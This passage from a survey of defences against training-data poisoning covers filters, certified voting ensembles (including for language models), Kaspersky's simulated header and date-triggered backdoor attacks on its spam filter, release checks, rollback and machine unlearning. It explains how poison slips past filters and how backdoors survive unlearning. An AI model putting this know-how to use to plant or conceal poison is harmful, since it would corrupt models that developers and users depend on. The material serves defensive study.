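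Filters have also done badly on fluent text written for language models. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a collection of maths problems. They tried several filters, including a language model that judged the quality of each example, and most configurations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which combines the share of the poison found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect filter scores 1. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that inspect or alter fine-tuning data and likewise concludes that poison can survive them. Checking examples one at a time can't reveal poison that becomes active only alongside clean data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

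### Filters for models that keep learning

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied how fast an attacker could move a logistic regression model to a chosen set of harmful parameters. The model updated after each example that passed a filter, which used averages computed from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter.

An attacker can poison a model quickly if the filter accepts examples, even small ones, that push the model straight from its current parameters toward the harmful ones. Each planted example can then close a fixed share of the remaining distance. If that share is 5%, 90 examples close 99% of the distance and 180 close 99.99%. A filter that limits only the overall size of an example always accepts some examples like these. If every example the filter accepts instead pushes the model away from the harmful parameters,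 the attacker can't reach them with any number of examples. In cases between these two, an attack may be fast, slow or impossible, depending on which examples the filter accepts.

The projection filter did best in experiments on tumour records, digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. It could block the attacks while accepting 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The distance filter was weaker, and the size limit was weakest.

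When the attacker wanted errors throughout the stream, the result also depended on how hard the task was. Wang and colleagues prove this with two artificial tasks, in which the attacker adds one example for every ten clean ones and the filter limits only their size. In the first, each input is a single number and its sign gives the label, so the model can learn the whole rule from any clean example. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, the model has 10,000 weights, and each clean example corrects only one of them, while a planted example can shift them all. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

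A strict filter also slows learning from clean data. In the experiments, error rates were usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of the clean examples. A filter that accepted only 30% kept out more poisoned data but left the model too little clean data to learn from.

### Discarding genuine minority examples

Filters that remove poisoned data can also discard a disproportionate share of clean examples from rare groups. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise blond hair using a dataset of face photos in which blond men were by far the rarest group. They planted a backdoor in 1% of the images and applied a filter that removes examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. The backdoor almost never worked afterwards, but the filter had removed blond men at nearly the same rate as poisoned images.

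With the filter unrestricted, accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%. It was 54.8% when the researchers prevented the filter from removing any blond men. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so an engineer who checked only that figure would miss the harm. A defence against poisoning can therefore create the kind of group bias that some attackers want.

Some training methods give extra weight to the examples that a model struggles to learn, rather than filtering them out, because many come from small groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that one such method also gave extra weight to nearly all the poison. The backdoor worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they kept the poison from getting the extra weight. Combining the method with the filter didn't solve the problem, since both use similar signs to pick out examples. A trusted reference set with enough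 examples from every group might help, but such sets are hard to collect.

*TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for training data that combines several types of media, warns that filters may remove legitimate examples from some sources more often than from others. It adds that a removal doesn't prove that the contributor meant harm.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of each training example without having to identify suspicious ones. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the models' most common prediction. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example can't move any others and affects only one model.

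Suppose 100 models vote on an email and the result is 70 to 30 for "spam". In the worst case, one poisoned example switches one vote, making it 69 to 31. After 19 poisoned examples the vote is still 51 to 49, so 19 can't overturn the result, whatever they contain. A twentieth could produce a tie. In general, the number of examples that can't change the result is

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part.

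This is a robustness certificate for one prediction. Even if the training data already contains up to 19 planted examples, the models would have given the same answer without them. The certificate covers every kind of poisoning described in earlier sections. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this includes backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

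The table shows results on three image datasets. The certified size is the number of training images that can be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
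| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

On the easy digits, the certificates cover attacks on nearly 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10, they cover attacks on only nine of the 50,000 images, and accuracy is far below the roughly 95% that a single ResNet-18 reached in the studies described earlier. Each of the 50 models is trained on only about 1,000 images and is right just 56% of the time alone. Using more models allows bigger margins in the vote, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes.

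The certificates are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi kept 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against up to 392 false labels.

Training takes little extra computation, since each model learns from a small part of the data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. Prediction adds more computation, because every prediction requires running all the models.

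*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several models, in a pattern that still limits its total influence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is true, there may not be much more to gain, because voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

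A more recent improvement accounts for how hard each model is to poison. The basic certificate assumes that one poisoned example can always switch a model's vote. If every model in the 70–30 vote provably needed at least three false labels to switch, an attacker would need at least 60 false labels to produce a tie. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates such limits exactly for very wide neural networks. When individual models were hard to poison, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. The method covers only false labels, and ordinary networks are narrower than the calculation requires.

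### Voting by the age of the data

A defense that relies on a limit on the number of poisoned examples is of little use if the attacker can open unlimited accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, rely on a limit on the attack's timing instead. They train one model on each month's data and let the most recent models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models vote and an attack began eight months ago, so it can have affected only the latest eight models. If the other 16 vote 13 to 3 for one answer, the attacker's eight votes can raise the runner-up only to 11, so the result stands no matter how many examples the attacker planted.

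They tested this by sorting news headlines published between 2012 and 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could guarantee that the answers for a sizeable share of headlines would not change under an attack that had begun at most 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted at most 6 to 9 months. Without an attack, accuracy was only slightly below the 54% of a single model trained on the latest month. The method requires training only one new model a month, as many companies would do anyway.

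The guarantee depends on dates that the attacker can't falsify, such as the time a server first received a message. It doesn't help against a patient attacker, because two years of gradual poisoning would affect all 24 models. Using more months would protect against longer attacks, but older models contain less information about current events. A model trained on the latest month classified 59.0% of world-news headlines correctly, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest 12 months.

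### Attackers who adapt as the model learns

Voting limits what each model can contribute, but many systems continuously update a single model. An attacker can watch that model change and choose each new example in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for this case. The attacker in this setting sees the model's parameters at every step and has a fixed chance, such as 5%, of supplying each new example. That example can be anything within a permitted range.

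Such an attacker might accept less damage now to prepare for more later, so limiting the damage from each step isn't enough. The researchers look for a function λ that puts a value on how well the model's current state prepares for future damage. They then find a number c such that, for every possible state θ and every permitted example,

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ_next)] − λ(θ) ≤ c

Here ℓ(θ) is the loss the attacker wants to raise, and E[λ(θ_next)] is the average value of λ after the next update. Over many updates, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed c, no matter how the attacker adapts.

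Finding a useful λ is hard, and Bose and colleagues can do it efficiently only for models that estimate an average and for linear classifiers. They tested classifiers on pairs of image classes, with the attacker supplying 1% to 5% of the examples, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified limit. When they used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, they found that poor choices left the model much more vulnerable. They also tested a linear reward model that predicted how helpful people would find a chatbot's answer. The reward models and chatbots that companies train are deep networks, for which the researchers leave finding a useful λ as an open problem.

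### Voting with language models

Until recently, almost all of these certificates were for classifiers. In a language model's answer, changing an early token can change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They also calculate how much poison an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful answer. This usually takes more poison than just changing the answer, because the attacker has to gather enough votes for that specific one.

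In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy learned from 100 of 50,000 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the group's choice. This is almost the most that 500 votes can guarantee, so the copies must have been nearly unanimous. The group chose the correct tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning.

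Running all 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the full set about six times faster, because the copies could share the rest of the network, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

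The guarantees were much weaker for longer answers. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on people's preferences between answers. With simple voting, they could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. Real attacks did less damage than these worst-case guarantees allow. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to promote a target such as Tesla, the attack worked up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but at most 5.7% of the time on a group of 20. No guarantee covers that much poison, so a better attack might do more damage.

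All the copies in these experiments started from the same pretrained model. If that model already contained a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer. A developer would have to pretrain more than 500 models, each on its own part of the text, to certify a language model against 250 poisoned documents in its pretraining data.

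## Checking updates and undoing damage

Filters and voting don't stop every attack, so a company that keeps retraining a model also has to check each new version and be able to undo a bad one. Bursztein recommends several such checks. The security company Kaspersky examined some of them by poisoning one of its own products, and describes the experiment in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* on its research site, Securelist.

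The product, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that holds suspicious emails while Kaspersky updates its other spam filters, which then rescan the emails. Its only input is technical headers, such as the message ID and the name of the sender's mail program. Kaspersky trains it on headers from customers' mail and uses the verdicts of its main spam filter as labels. An attacker who wants to block a rival company's mail can therefore send Kaspersky's customers obvious spam with headers that imitate the rival's. The main filter correctly labels these messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

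The researchers simulated this by adding poisoned headers to samples of training and test data, at rates from 0.1% to 10%. Above 5%, the model was strongly biased towards quarantining the rival's real mail. With 100 million training emails, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably catch. The researchers also tested a backdoor based on the time that some mail programs include in the message ID. They gave the poisoned messages a timestamp from the day of the model's release. A poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100,000 messages in the same example, was enough to shift the model towards quarantining the rival's mail on that day.

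Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision (the share of messages it flags as spam that are spam) or recall (the share of spam it flags). The poisoned messages in the test data were spam, so flagging them counted as correct, and the rival's legitimate mail was probably too rare to affect the totals.

### Limiting what each source contributes

A company can start protecting the next update while it collects the data. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user or internet address can contribute, or giving less weight to each further example from the same source. If 100,000 honest users each report three messages and a spammer reports 2,000 from each of 50 accounts, the spammer supplies 25% of the labels. A limit of ten reports per account cuts that to 0.17%. If an account's second report instead counted half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so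 on, the spammer's share of the total weight would be 0.22%.

With the limit in place, the spammer would need 10,000 accounts to get back to 25%. That is harder but possible, and Securelist points out that attackers can use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to spread their messages over many addresses. Even the 500 labels the limit allows could outnumber the honest ones for a single company's mail. A patient attacker can also stay under the limit in every update.

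Grouping similar examples can help when attackers have many accounts. The NIST (2025) taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues mentions an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects malware samples, in which someone submitted many slightly different versions of one ransomware family to make detectors misclassify it. Counting close variants as one contribution would reduce their influence, but the developer would have to decide how similar two files must be to be grouped.

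### Comparing the old and new models

After retraining, the company can run the new model beside the old one on the same traffic, while only the old model's decisions take effect. Bursztein calls this a dark launch, although Securelist uses the term for a release to a small group of customers. The company can also run both models on stored data, which is called backtesting.

This comparison needs far fewer labels than measuring each week's error rate separately, which took about 190,000 labelled messages a week to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.2%. When two spam filters disagree about a message, exactly one is right, so the company only has to label the disagreements. Suppose only the new filter is wrong on 0.3% of messages, and only the old filter is wrong on 0.1%. The new filter's error rate is then 0.2 percentage points higher, and it is wrong in three quarters of the disagreements. Detecting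 that takes about 30 labelled disagreements, at the same significance level and power. If retraining changes more verdicts, so that the shares are 2.1% and 1.9%, detecting the same 0.2-point rise takes about 3,100.

A company that accepts a slightly worse model each week can still let a gradual attack through, so it should also compare the new model with one from several months ago.

Kaspersky's researchers compared the two models' scores on legitimate mail. Standard statistical tests weren't useful. With a lot of data, they found significant differences even between two clean models, and smaller samples often contained none of the targeted messages. The researchers switched to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

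W = ∫ |F_old(s) − F_new(s)| ds

F(s) is the share of messages that score below s. If 1% of messages move from a score of 0.1 to 0.9 and the other scores don't change, W is 0.008. To decide what counts as unusual, the researchers measured how much W normally varies between models trained on clean data from different periods. The test detected the poisoned models without flagging clean ones, but it missed the attack when the researchers delayed it by using a timestamp a year after the release, because the old and new models behaved alike on all current mail.

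This test could also miss a very narrow attack. If the rival's mail makes up 0.01% of legitimate traffic, the same change in its scores gives a W of 0.00008, which normal variation could easily hide. The distance also doesn't depend on which messages have which scores. If two companies with equal amounts of mail swapped scores, W would be zero, but a message-by-message comparison would show the change.

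### Testing on a golden dataset

Bursztein says a new model has to classify a golden dataset accurately before release, and that the dataset should include known attacks as well as normal content. The company chooses and labels the examples itself, so an attacker can't poison them through the usual feedback, which is how Kaspersky's test data was poisoned.

The company should also check the results for each group, because overall accuracy can hide errors on a single sender's mail. The dataset can't include every sender, though, so this check would miss an attack on a sender left out of it. A group with only a few examples can also score badly by chance.

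The pass mark should be a fixed minimum. If each new model only had to score close to the last one, a gradual attack would get through. Securelist also questions how long a golden dataset stays current as mail changes.

Ordinary golden messages also don't contain a backdoor's trigger. Kaspersky could have tested the same messages with future dates, but only if it suspected that the trigger was a date. Some methods search for a trigger automatically by looking for a small pattern that makes a model misclassify many different inputs. NIST notes that these methods generally assume a fixed pattern, and that most defences against backdoors target image classifiers. Another method trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models, but this requires training thousands of example models first.

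### Releasing in stages and rolling back

Releasing a new model to 1% of users first can limit the harm from problems that testing missed. This would have protected most customers from Kaspersky's release-day backdoor, because the trigger would have expired before the full release, but an attacker could choose a later date. A narrow attack may also go unnoticed during the trial. If the rival sends 2,000 emails a day to the provider's users, only about 20 would reach the trial group, and the recipients may not know they are missing anything. Trial users' opinions can also mislead, as they did with OpenAI's flattering model.

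Feedback on the released model can cause further harm if the company acts on it automatically. Bursztein advises against linking user reports directly to penalties. The company should first assess whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence.

If something goes wrong after release, the company needs a way to stop updates, switch back to an earlier model and find out what happened. Bursztein recommends testing this process in advance, including who to call and how to pause processing during the investigation. OWASP recommends using deployment tools that support rollback and storing a fingerprint of each approved model to check whether anyone has altered it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal data poisoning, because the poisoned data affects the model during training, before the company approves it.

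Switching back to last week's model works well against a sudden attack, but if someone has been poisoning the data at a steady rate for ten weeks, that model still has about nine tenths of the damage. To undo all of it, the company would have to go back to a model more than ten weeks old and lose everything the model had learned from honest users since then. It could recover some of that by retraining on the newer data, but the poison would damage the model again unless the company removed it first.

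### Tracing errors to training examples

An investigator can look for the poison by starting with one wrong decision and finding which training examples contributed most to it. NIST calls this poison forensics. Influence functions are one possible tool, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) applies them to poisoned models, including ones attacked by gradient matching, where checking the labels wouldn't help. Once the investigator has found a few suspicious examples, records of their source and arrival time may lead to others.

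The search usually has to find nearly all the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers manipulated 1% of the training data. Even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them, the rest still caused harm. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 500 would be poisoned and 100 would remain after retraining. The backdoor experiments with language models also showed that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to implant a backdoor.

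Some training methods reduce the retraining needed after examples are removed. If a company trains 100 models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote, removing five examples means retraining at most five models. If it trains a separate model on each month's data, it can drop the models from the months of the attack. With a single large model, the company has to retrain from the last clean version, which may mean starting from scratch.

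### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of chosen training examples without full retraining. Researchers developed it largely to comply with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, but it could also be used against poisoned data. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that several methods reduced the damage from flipped labels, though none removed it completely.

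Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They told each method exactly which examples were poisoned and allowed it up to 10% of the computation of the original training. They attacked ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

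The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after an indiscriminate attack, using the full 10% of computation. A model retrained without the poison reached 89.2%.

| Method | 1.5% poisoned | 2% poisoned | 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy of the model | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
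| Continue training only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The paper's title is too strong for indiscriminate attacks. At the highest poisoning rate, continuing to train on clean data recovered about 17 of the 20 points of accuracy the model had lost. But the same method typically failed against targeted poisoning by gradient matching, even though overall accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model. Reversing the training steps reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in ResNet-18 but not in GPT-2. After the indiscriminate attack, it left ResNet-18 with 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes.

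Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples change a model's parameters more than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more training. Poisoned examples also change the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects. Suppose a spammer teaches a linear spam filter that a rare phrase means "legitimate". Training on clean messages without the phrase doesn't correct its weight, because the gradient for that weight is zero on those messages. The researchers' experiments with simple linear models support both explanations but don't prove that the same thing happens in deep networks.

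They also showed that a common test for unlearning can be misleading. It checks whether the model still has an unusually low loss on the deleted examples, as it often does on data it has trained on. Most methods did well on this test. The researchers then added random noise ξ, with standard deviation ε, to some training examples and later measured

I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, noise-free input. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, I averages zero. On this test, none of the eight methods fully removed the traces, including methods that had looked successful before.

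Unlearning may work better on simple backdoors. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. The method weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the remaining data. All the poisoned images in such an attack share a trigger, so a few of them are probably enough to identify the relevant parameters. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Images poisoned by gradient matching share no visible pattern, and the original Selective Synaptic Dampening was one of the eight methods that failed in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

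A later comparison, *MUBox* (2025), tested unlearning on flipped labels and backdoors, again with the poison already identified. The results varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method kept the model accurate when it had to remove 2,500 poisoned examples but not when it had to remove 5,000.

Attackers can also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply specially designed data and later ask the company to delete it. The data makes some unlearning methods much slower, so the company loses the computational savings it used them for.

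### Official guidance and law

Government guidance recommends many of the same controls. NIST says companies can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. To reduce the risk, it recommends restricting access to training data, checking the data, and keeping verifiable records of where it came from.

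NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises companies to test a model again each time they add new data or user feedback, and to protect that data as carefully as the original training data. It also recommends recording every change in a signed log that nobody can edit afterwards, and using hashes to detect tampering. These records would help an investigator trace an attack, but they don't show whether the data is true. For example, the log would record a spammer's false "not spam" report as a valid contribution from a real account.

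The EU's AI Act requires some protection for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. An ordinary spam filter probably isn't covered. The text on the Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It also mentions backup plans as a way to make systems more robust.

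Article 15 separately requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such feedback loops can occur without an attacker, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats them as a cause of natural changes in data. For example, if a lender's model wrongly rejects one group, the lender can't collect evidence that people in that group would have repaid. Article 15 sets no numerical limits on poisoning or bias, so companies have to judge what level of protection is appropriate.

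These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that introduces a credit-scoring model before December 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 15 unless it significantly changes the design.
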